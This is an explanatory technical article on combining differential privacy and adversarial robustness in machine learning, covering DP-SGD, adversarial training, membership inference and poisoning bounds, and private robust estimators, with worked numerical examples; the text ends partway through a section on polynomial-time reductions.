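# Training models that are both differentially private and adversarially robust

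## Differential privacy, adversarial examples and how models are trained against each risk

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Applied to training, it protects the people in the training data from someone who inspects the finished model. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its answer when someone makes a small change to an input to fool it, which protects the people who rely on the model. The standard methods for training a model to have either property modify stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time on random batches of training examples.

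A hospital that trains a classifier to spot tumours in chest scans could need both differential privacy and adversarial robustness. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, point out that being in a hospital's training set reveals that someone was a patient there. An outsider who can work out whether a given scan was in the set (a membership inference attack) therefore learns something confidential without recovering any scan. Meanwhile, a clinic that bills for treatment based on the classifier's output has a reason to alter a scan so that a healthy lung is classified as diseased. Adversarial training, the usual defence against altered inputs, tends to make membership inference easier. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a similar pattern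 with attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a classifier, where leakage closely tracked adversarial robustness across 13 defences and training methods.

### Differential privacy

Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record. Such datasets are neighbours. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, or (ε, δ)-DP, if for every pair of neighbours, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

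$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

For model training, M is the whole training procedure and its output is the final set of parameters. The privacy budget is (ε, δ), and smaller values mean more privacy. The guarantee is called "pure" DP when δ = 0 and "approximate" DP when δ is small but positive, in which case δ is roughly the probability that the e^ε bound fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

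The factor e^ε is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) sets out an equivalent form of the definition as limits on the error rates of anyone guessing who was in the training set. Suppose an attacker tolerates wrongly accusing 1% of the people who were not in it. At ε = 1 and a tiny δ, that attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the people who were. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which gives almost no protection. But an attacker who tolerates wrongly accusing only one non-member in 100,000 still finds at most about 3% of the members at ε = 8, so a privacy budget that looks weak can still give some protection against attackers who need to be sure. Researchers who run membership inference attacks therefore report the share of members found at a low rate of false accusations.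 *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this practice to the "reasonably likely" standard in European data protection law.

Differential privacy (DP) does not stop a model from learning facts about people in general. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen whether or not he took part, so the rise is not a privacy loss under DP. Similarly, DP allows the hospital's classifier to learn which shadows indicate a tumour, but limits how much the classifier can depend on any one patient's scan.

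When comparing papers, it matters how each defines neighbouring datasets. Under the add-or-remove rule used above, replacing one person's record with another's counts as two changes, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes. An algorithm with a given ε for adding or removing a record may therefore have up to twice that ε for replacing one.

Three properties follow from the definition alone, so they hold for every DP algorithm. The formulas here are from *Differentially-Private Clustering of Easy Instances* (2021).

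- **Post-processing:** any further computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm is also (ε, δ)-DP, so long as it does not go back to the data.
- **Composition:** running an (ε₁, δ₁)-DP algorithm and an (ε₂, δ₂)-DP algorithm on the same data costs at most (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) in total.
- **Group privacy:** for datasets that differ in k records, the guarantee weakens to (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ).

Group privacy guarantees weaken quickly as the group grows. If a patient contributed ten scans and the hospital trained with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per scan, the formula gives ε = 10 and a δ above 2 for the patient. Because δ is a probability, this bound guarantees nothing. The hospital would do better to treat all of one patient's scans as a single record from the start.

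### DP-SGD

One could train a model normally and add noise to the final parameters. The trouble, as Abadi and colleagues explain, is that nobody has a useful bound on how much one example can move those parameters, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. They instead limit each example's influence at every step of training. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, draws each of the N training examples into the current batch independently with probability q = L/N, so that L is the expected batch size. It computes the gradient of the loss separately for each drawn example, shrinks any gradient longer than a clipping norm C down to length C, adds up the results, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Then it divides by L and takes an ordinary descent step with learning rate η:

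$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Here g_i is the gradient for example i and σ is the noise multiplier. Take a model with two parameters, a batch of three examples and C = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
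| 3 | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2). If the noise drawn with σ = 1 is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.9). After dividing this sum by 3, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the parameters by about (−0.013, −0.030).

Removing example 1 changes the clipped sum to (0.3, −0.6), a shift of exactly length 1, whereas the unclipped sum would shift by 5. No example can shift the clipped sum by more than C, so noise proportional to C is enough to hide any one of them. Clipping also changes the descent direction, even before noise is added. The original gradients add up to (3.3, 2.4), which points about 36 degrees above the horizontal axis, while the clipped sum points only about 13 degrees above it.

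In a batch of three, the noise is much larger than the clipped gradient sum. A bigger batch helps because the sum can grow with the batch size L while the noise stays the same. A bigger model makes the problem worse because noise is added to every coordinate. For a model with d parameters, the total length of the noise is typically σC√d. With a million parameters and σ = C = 1, that length is about 1,000, while the clipped sum can be no longer than the number of examples in the batch.

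Each training step adds to the privacy loss, and privacy accounting bounds the total over the T steps of a run. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss in more detail than general composition theorems do. The resulting bound on ε grows roughly like q√T/σ. In their example, each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. The moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26 for this run, while the best general theorem available at the time gave ε ≈ 9.34, so most of the larger figure came from looseness in the older bound. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees the final parameters, knows the training procedure and controls all the training data except the example being protected.

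### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The adversarial literature mostly writes ε for the size of an attack, but here ε always refers to privacy, and ρ is the attack radius, the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Some of the original papers use these symbols differently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε for the radius and ρ for the training loss, while *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) uses ρ for the noise multiplier.

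An adversarial example for an input x with true label y is an input x′ within distance ρ of x that the model misclassifies. This is tampering at test time. Corrupting training, as a Byzantine worker (a participant in distributed training who may send arbitrary updates) can do, is a separate problem. Distance is usually measured with one of two norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ρ. Under the ℓ2 norm, ρ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale) or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. These radii are not equivalent, since moving all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about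 1.7.

To find adversarial examples, attackers run gradient steps on the image instead of the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\rho(x)}\!\left[x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{t}}\,\ell(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right],$$

where ℓ is the loss, α is the step size, B_ρ(x) is the set of images within ρ of the original, and Π moves any image that has left this set back to the nearest point inside it. The sign function gives each pixel a full step in whichever direction raises the loss. With ρ = 8 and α = 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps getting pushed upward reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with α = ρ.

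Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\rho(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Trainers approximate the inner maximisation, which represents the attacker, by running PGD on each image in the batch. They then take an ordinary SGD step on the altered images to carry out the outer minimisation. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case image, but it requires a smoothness that most networks lack and an exact maximum that PGD does not provide. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the maxima it reached had very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that PGD comes close to the strongest attack that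 uses only gradients.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps per image needs eight gradient computations per update, where normal training needs one. Robustness also requires larger networks, as small ones trained against PGD have collapsed into predicting the same class for every input. This seems to conflict with DP-SGD, whose total noise grows with the number of parameters.

Training with a one-step attack saves compute but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at ρ = 8/255 classified 84.89% of unchanged images correctly but none under a strong attack.

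### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the Pareto frontier

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated radius, and it depends heavily on the attack. The main CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% clean, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The current standard is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one training method scores 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on a model's accuracy against the best possible attacker, whereas a DP guarantee is a proof that covers every attacker. Robustness can also be proved, commonly through randomized smoothing, which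 takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of an input.

Adversarially robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, even without differential privacy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Robust models have improved greatly since 2017, but at that radius the clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models is still on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

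When models are compared on several measures at once, there is usually no single best one, so it is useful to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give an example with three measures. They trained four networks, one normally and three with different forms of adversarial training at ρ = 8/255, and ran membership inference on each. The last column gives the score of the better of two attacks, each using the threshold most favourable to the attacker. Blind guessing would score 50%.

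| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Membership inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.01% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Distributional (penalises large changes, no hard limit) | 90.10% | 25.92% | 67.16% |
| Difference-based (penalises a gap between clean and attacked outputs) | 87.99% | 46.50% | 67.08% |
| PGD | 87.25% | 46.61% | 75.67% |

All four networks are on the frontier, but the PGD network only barely qualifies. Its robust accuracy is 0.11 points higher than the difference-based network's, a margin that might well vanish on retraining. It has lower clean accuracy and does more than eight points worse on membership inference. Being on the frontier can therefore mean very little, and the distances between models deserve as much attention as their ranking.

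The PGD network leaks so much because its robustness is largely confined to the images it trained on. Under adversarial attack, it correctly classifies 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore perturb an image, check how much the network's confidence changes, and use that to guess whether the image was in the training set. The last column, like robust accuracy, reflects only the attacks that Song and colleagues tried, and a better attack could raise it. For a model trained with DP-SGD, one can instead report ε, which limits the success of any attack, including future ones.

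## What a privacy guarantee does and does not say about robustness

A privacy guarantee also limits how much damage a single malicious training record can do, because it limits how much the model can depend on any one record. It does not imply that the model will resist adversarial examples.

### Training records, test inputs and updates

Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to at least three kinds of tampering. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes training records, for instance by adding mislabelled scans to the hospital's dataset. In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves training alone and uses adversarial examples at test time. The third kind can occur when several hospitals keep their own scans and send model updates to a central server. A Byzantine worker can then send an update that no real dataset would produce.

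| What the adversary changes | Does (ε, δ)-DP training limit the effect? |
|---|---|
| Training records | Yes, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of records grows |
| A test input | No |
| Updates sent by participants | Only if a trusted server clips each participant's update and adds the noise itself |

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input, for example by planting training scans that carry a small white square and the label "healthy", then adding the same square to a test scan. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set four separate limits on such an attacker: how many training records may change, how far their features and their labels may move, and how far the test input may move. DP-SGD helps only against the changes to the training data. To extend a certificate for DP-SGD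 to cover altered test images, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) has to add separate Gaussian noise to the image at inference.

In federated learning, whether DP limits the effect of malicious updates depends on who adds the noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a trusted server that clips each participant's whole update and adds noise to the sum. Each participant then counts as one record, so DP limits the effect of a few malicious participants. Under local DP, participants add the noise themselves, and a malicious participant can skip that step.

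Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, use a simple survey to show that the noise protecting honest participants also makes the results easier to manipulate. Each participant holds a value of +1 or −1 and reports it truthfully with probability 55%, which gives ε ≈ 0.2. The average report is only a tenth of the true average, so the server multiplies it by ten. If 1% of participants follow the protocol but lie about their value, changing −1 to +1, the estimate moves by about 0.02. If they instead change their reports from −1 to +1, it moves by 0.2, ten times as much.

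### How much poisoning a privacy budget can absorb

The limit on poisoning comes from group privacy. Let S be an outcome that the attacker wants, such as the set of all models that misread a particular scan. Change the clean dataset D into a poisoned dataset D_k one record at a time. Under pure DP, each change multiplies the probability of S by at most e^ε, so after k changes

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S].$$

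With five changed records, the factor is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 at ε = 0.1 and e^5 ≈ 148 at ε = 1. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misreads the scan. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise that chance to at most 1.65%. At ε = 1, the formula gives 148%, which is no limit. Applying the same inequality to the models that read the scan correctly limits the chance of a misreading to 99.3%, which is hardly better. Since replacing a record counts as two changes, replacing five records gives factors of about 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and 22,000 at ε = 1.

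DP-SGD gives approximate DP, so the bound also includes the additive term k·e^(kε)·δ. With k = 5 records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this term is about 0.74%. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance on clean data could then have a chance of up to 0.76%, and nearly all of that comes from the additive term.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same reasoning to derive a minimum number of poisoned records. The attacker has a non-negative loss that measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. Under pure DP, k poisoned records cannot push the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data, so reducing it by a factor of τ takes at least ln(τ)/ε records. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least 3 at ε = 1. The expected loss can never reach zero under pure DP, but it can with a positive δ.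 If the expected loss on clean data is half the maximum loss and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's formula stops giving any protection at 12 records for ε = 1 and at 86 records for ε = 0.1.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners and did less damage than the theory allows, so the real protection may be better than the bound. But the bound is useful only for a handful of poisoned records. An attacker who controls 1% of a 50,000-image training set controls 500 records, and at ε = 0.1 the factor in the bound is e^(500 × 0.1), or about 5 × 10²¹. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021) point out in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* that contamination-robust estimators can withstand a fixed fraction of bad records, but only under assumptions about how the honest data are distributed, which DP does not need.

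For DP-SGD, the general formula is looser than necessary because the sampling probability q is small, so members of a group seldom land in the same batch. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) accounts for this by treating the number of group members in a batch as a binomial random variable, with each member shifting the clipped sum by at most C. In the paper's example, with 2,000 steps, q = 1%, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a widely used library that relied on the general formula returned ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more. The formula needs the single-record guarantee at an extremely small δ, where the library's arithmetic became unstable. Ganesh's method avoids this, though he still treats k times the single-record ε as a lower bound for a group of k.

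The bound compares the poisoned model with a private model trained on clean data, which may itself perform poorly. Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy always tightened the limit on the attacker's success. But the number of malicious participants that provably could not change a prediction was highest at a moderate ε, because at a very small ε the noise left too small a gap between the most likely class and the runner-up.

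Auditors can also use group privacy to check a claimed ε. If planting five records changes the probability of some outcome by more than a factor of e^(5ε), and δ is negligible, the training run did not have the ε its developers claimed. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses poisoning in this way to test DP-SGD.

### Why DP does not imply resistance to adversarial examples

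Xie and colleagues begin by observing that a DP algorithm's output should change little when one record changes, so its predictions should be "less impacted by a small amount of perturbation". This is right for poisoned records. Applied to adversarial examples, the argument is that DP and robustness are both kinds of stability, so a DP model resists adversarial examples.

DP is a kind of stability. *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the loss lies between 0 and 1, changing one training record changes the expected loss on any fixed test point by at most 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε). Ignoring δ, this bound is 0.095 at ε = 0.1 and 0.63 at ε = 1. Robustness is also a kind of stability, since a model is robust at x if its prediction stays the same for every x′ within distance ρ.

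Differential privacy (DP) does not imply adversarial robustness. A prediction depends on the training data D and the input x. DP limits how much the distribution of predictions at a fixed input can change when D is replaced by a neighboring dataset D′, but not how much it can change when x is replaced by a perturbed input x′. Suppose models trained on D call a diseased scan "diseased" 99% of the time and a slightly altered copy "diseased" 1% of the time. This is compatible with any ε, even ε = 0, as long as training on D′ gives the same two percentages.

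DP-SGD works because nobody can predict the noise it adds during training. By test time, the trainer has drawn that noise and the parameters are fixed, so an attacker who has them can run PGD on the model as on any other.

Differential privacy can give certified radii if we treat the pixels of the test image as the records and a noisy prediction as the algorithm. But as Xie and colleagues note, adding noise to test inputs does not make the training private.

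Two constructed cases show that neither property implies the other.

A training algorithm can have the strongest possible privacy guarantee and still return a model with no robustness. Song and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had good clean accuracy but misclassified every image under PGD. Suppose a training algorithm receives a new, confidential set of photographs of the same ten classes, ignores them, and always returns this network. Its output doesn't depend on the new photographs, so it has ε = 0 and δ = 0 with respect to them.

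An algorithm that ignores its data is an extreme case, and it only rules out a general guarantee that private training yields robust models. Networks trained with DP-SGD might still tend to be more or less robust than networks trained without it. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that DP-SGD lowered robustness in some settings and raised it in others, and finds no explicit mathematical connection between privacy and robustness.

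**Robust but not private.** Suppose a blood test gives healthy people a value between −1 and 1 and sick people a value between 9 and 11. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training record and gives a new patient the label of the closest record. A healthy patient is at most 2 away from any stored healthy record and at least 8 away from any stored sick one. If an attacker shifts the patient's value by ρ, these distances become at most 2 + ρ and at least 8 − ρ, so the label cannot change for any ρ below 3. The same holds for sick patients.

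The model is a list of patients' records. If D contains Alice's record and D′ does not, the event "Alice's record is in the list" has probability 1 under D and 0 under D′. Differential privacy then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which fails for every ε unless δ = 1.

Hiding the list and only answering queries does not protect Alice's privacy, because a single query can reveal whether she is in the data. Suppose her value of 0.8 is the highest among the healthy records, the next highest is 0.4, and the lowest sick value is 9.2. A query at 4.9 returns "healthy" if Alice is in the data, because 0.8 is 4.1 away and 9.2 is 4.3 away. Without her, the closest healthy record is 4.5 away, so the answer is "sick".

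A fixed cutoff at 5 solves the same problem and is both private and robust. It is private because it does not depend on the data, and robust because no shift smaller than 4 changes its predictions. So privacy and robustness are independent here and do not conflict.

### The claim that adversarial training is already private

In the other direction, He et al. claim that adversarial training with ordinary SGD, without clipping or added noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private. If this were true in the usual sense, a robust model trained this way would have a privacy guarantee without any added privacy mechanism.

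They get the randomness that DP needs from the random choice of batches. They assume that the gradient of a batch follows a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian), centred on the gradient of the whole training set and with scale b. Let L be the largest gradient that any adversarially perturbed example can produce. Replacing one of the N training examples moves the full gradient by at most 2L/N. Under the Laplace assumption, that changes the probability density of any observed gradient by a factor of at most e^(2L/(Nb)). Adding up the privacy loss over T steps gives, to leading order,

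$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{2L}{Nb}\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Adversarial training usually has larger gradients than normal training. He et al. call the ratio of the largest gradient in adversarial training to the largest in normal training the "robustified intensity", and ε grows in proportion to it.

He and colleagues' experiments use 50,000 training images and 80,000 steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula then gives ε ≈ 0.054 × L/b, so ε depends entirely on L and b. In DP-SGD, the trainer sets the corresponding quantities through the clipping norm and the noise multiplier, but He and colleagues do not enforce L. They describe finding the true maximum as technically impossible and instead estimate gradient maxima from batches, which could miss a rare example with a much larger gradient.

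The scale b is a bigger problem because it is a property of the data. He and colleagues support the Laplace assumption with histograms of 10 million gradient-noise values each, which look roughly Laplacian. But the histograms come from normal training, and the assumption is about adversarial training. More importantly, they show the typical shape of the noise, while DP needs a bound that holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output.

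It is easy to find a dataset with no such bound. One example, based on a construction that Ganesh uses for a different purpose, has a model with one parameter and a loss whose gradient is 0 on every example except Alice's, where it is −1. The parameter moves only when Alice is in the batch, which happens about 205 times in 80,000 steps with batches of 128 if the dataset includes her. Anyone who sees the final parameter can tell whether she was in the dataset, so no finite ε holds for any meaningful δ. Without Alice, the batch noise and b are both exactly zero. DP-SGD would add the same amount of noise at every step whether or not the dataset included her.

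Real datasets are less extreme, but the weakness is the same. Batch noise comes from disagreement between examples, so it is small where most examples agree, which is also where an unusual patient stands out most. An attacker who can plant training records can also change the noise, but a DP guarantee still holds when the dataset is poisoned, as *Truth Serum* (2022) points out.

In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) tried to measure how much privacy SGD's own randomness provides. They trained models on neighbouring datasets with many random seeds and compared the variation between seeds with the largest difference that one example made. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights more than changing an example did. Even so, the implied ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 for logistic regression, and above 40 for neural networks,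 which have many more parameters. These figures assume normally distributed noise, and they treat values above 1 only as a ratio of sensitivity to noise, because the theorem behind the formula does not apply there. Taken literally, ε = 40 would allow one example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷.

He and colleagues' comparison of adversarial and normal training is better supported than their guarantee. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a range of attack radii, membership inference became more accurate as the robustified intensity rose, which agrees with Song and colleagues' results.

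## Turning robust estimators into private ones, and back

Privacy and robustness are nearly equivalent when the goal is to estimate a property of a population, such as its mean, median or covariance (how its variables vary together), from data that someone may have corrupted. An estimator has contamination robustness if it stays accurate after an adversary who can see all the data chooses a fraction of the records and replaces them with arbitrary values.

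Papers on this subject define neighbouring datasets by replacement, so in this section ε limits the effect of replacing one record.

### A private median

The simplest way to publish a statistic privately is to add random noise in proportion to its sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record could change the statistic in any possible dataset. This works well for a count, which changes by at most 1, but badly for a median. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1,000,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 is 0, but replacing one 0 with 1,000,000 moves it to 1,000,000. Few real datasets look like this, but the noise has to be large enough for the ones that do, even when the actual dataset doesn't.

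Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, pointed out that statisticians already had estimators that barely react to a few bad records, and that these are "an excellent starting point" for private ones. But statisticians prove robustness for data from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, while a privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset. Dwork and Lei's method, Propose-Test-Release, therefore tests the dataset first. For the median, their algorithm divides the number line into narrow bins and computes how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin. If that number is above a threshold, which is about 87 for a dataset of 10,000 records, it publishes the median with noise about as wide as a bin. Otherwise it publishes nothing. The test is itself private, so a refusal reveals little about the data. Noise in the test can occasionally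 let an unstable dataset through, so the method gives approximate DP rather than pure DP.

The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, always gives an answer and satisfies pure DP. It scores every candidate answer and draws one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, e^(ε·score/2). If replacing one record changes no score by more than 1, each weight and the sum of the weights change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

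Harvard University's *Exponential Mechanism and Statistical Inference to Populations* (2025) defines a rank-based score for the median. A candidate y scores the smaller of the number of records at or below y and the number at or above y. Goldberg's *Notes on the Exponential Mechanism* (2012) uses the dataset 1, 100, 102, 104, 105, 200, 365, whose median is 104. The candidate 103 has three records at or below it and four at or above it, so it scores 3. The table shows results for ε = 1 when the allowed answers are the whole numbers from 1 to 400. The last column is for a dataset of 70 records, with each of the seven numbers repeated ten times, which makes every score ten times as large.

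| Candidates | Score (7 records) | Probability (7 records) | Probability (70 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 4 | 1.0% | 97.6% |
| 102, 103, 105 | 3 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 100, 101, 106–200 | 2 | 34.9% | 0.4% |
| 1–99, 201–365 | 1 | 57.7% | 0.01% |
| 366–400 | 0 | 4.6% | almost 0 |

With seven records, the mechanism is close to useless. The right answer is more likely than any other single candidate, but hundreds of poor candidates together outweigh it. With 70 records, the gaps between scores are wide enough that the mechanism usually picks the right answer.

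*Exponential Mechanism and Inverse Sensitivity*, a set of lecture notes by He (2026), gives the general bound. With M candidates, the probability that the chosen answer scores more than (2/ε)(t + ln M) below the best one is at most e^(−t). For 400 candidates and ε = 1, the answer is within 18 ranks of the best with at least 95% probability. That is a large error in a dataset of 70 but a negligible one in a dataset of 10,000. With a million candidates, the figure rises only to 34 ranks, because the bound grows with the logarithm of M.

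On the dataset of zeros and millions, the mechanism's output is still private but useless as an estimate of the median. If the allowed answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000,000, then 0 scores 4 and every other candidate scores 3, so the output is nearly uniform over the range. Even with ten copies of each record, the mechanism would return 0 only about once in 6,700 draws.

### From any robust estimator to a private one

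In the seven-record example, 4 minus a candidate's score is the number of records one would have to replace to make that candidate the median. That number is zero for 104, one for 103, two for 150 and four for 400. Replacements can be counted this way for any estimator, and researchers had already used such scores before Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) showed, in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, that if the estimator is robust, the resulting private estimator is accurate. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) arrived at the same construction independently in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*.

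Let T be a robust estimator of some quantity with D coordinates, and let err(k) be the largest error T can make after an adversary replaces k of the n records. Choose k₀ so that err(k₀) is an acceptable error. The reduction then has two steps:

1. Score each candidate θ by the smallest number of records one would have to replace for T to return something within err(k₀) of θ.
2. Draw θ with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

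Replacing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the result is ε-DP whether or not T is robust. (Hopkins and colleagues leave out the 2 and get 2ε-DP.) Robustness matters only for accuracy, because it ensures that low-scoring candidates are close to the truth. If a candidate has score t, some replacement of t records makes T return a value within err(k₀) of it. T's error after t replacements is at most err(t), so the candidate is within err(k₀) + err(t) of the truth, which is at most 2·err(t) when t is at least k₀.

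High-scoring candidates can be far from it, and there are many more of them, just as there were many poor candidates for the median. In D dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the D-th power of its radius. All candidates within err(k₀) of T's actual output have score 0, and those with score t fit in a ball of radius 2·err(t). The probability of drawing a candidate with score t is therefore at most

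$$\left(\frac{2\,\mathrm{err}(t)}{\mathrm{err}(k_0)}\right)^{D} e^{-\varepsilon t/2}.$$

The first factor counts bad candidates and the second is the penalty on each. For the private estimator to fail with probability at most p, the penalty must outweigh the count at every t above k₀. Up to constants and small logarithmic terms, this requires εt to exceed D·ln(2·err(t)/err(k₀)) + ln(1/p). The private version needs less data when T's error grows more slowly with the number of corrupted records.

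Hopkins and colleagues apply this to the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Let a be the target error and suppose the mean is known to lie within R of the origin. With enough data, a good robust estimator has an error of about a plus the corrupted fraction, so k₀ is about a·n. At t ≈ a·n, the ratio of errors is a constant and the condition becomes n ≳ d/(aε). When the adversary controls most of the records, the estimate can be anywhere in the allowed range, and the condition becomes n ≳ d·ln(R)/ε. Adding the d/a² records that anyone needs, even without privacy, gives

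$$n \;\approx\; \frac{d}{a^2} + \frac{d}{a\varepsilon} + \frac{d\ln R}{\varepsilon}.$$

For d = 100, a = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and about 700 at ε = 1, so privacy adds relatively little to the data needed. At ε = 0.1, they are 10,000, 10,000 and about 6,900, so privacy accounts for well over half of the data. These figures ignore constants, so they are useful only for comparing the terms with one another. For this problem, no pure-DP estimator can do better by more than a constant factor.

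The reduction isn't always this efficient, because the volume argument counts every candidate in the ball, including some that T would never return however the adversary chose the t records. For estimating every coordinate of the mean to within a, the general bound has a privacy term of d/(aε). A finer analysis by Hopkins and colleagues replaces it with d^(2/3)/(aε^(2/3)) + √d/(aε). For d = 1,000 and ε = 1, this reduces the term from 1,000/a to about 130/a, although the d·ln(R)/ε term remains.

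Pure DP also needs the bound R, because without it an adversary who controls half the records can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Approximate DP removes this need by discarding candidates with high scores and returning no answer when no candidate has a low score. In the sample bound, ln(1/δ)/ε then replaces d·ln(R)/ε. This places a stronger requirement on T. For every dataset, including ones that no sensible distribution would produce, T must either return no answer or give one that stays nearly the same when some of the records change. The requirement covers every dataset because the privacy proof depends on T's stability, whereas accuracy could rely on typical data.

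### Which versions run in polynomial time

As stated, the reduction cannot be run in reasonable time. Computing a single score seems to require searching over all possible replacement datasets, and sampling from the resulting distribution may be hard in high dimensions even when the scores are known. Asi and colleagues' version preserves the robust estimator's accuracy but not its speed.

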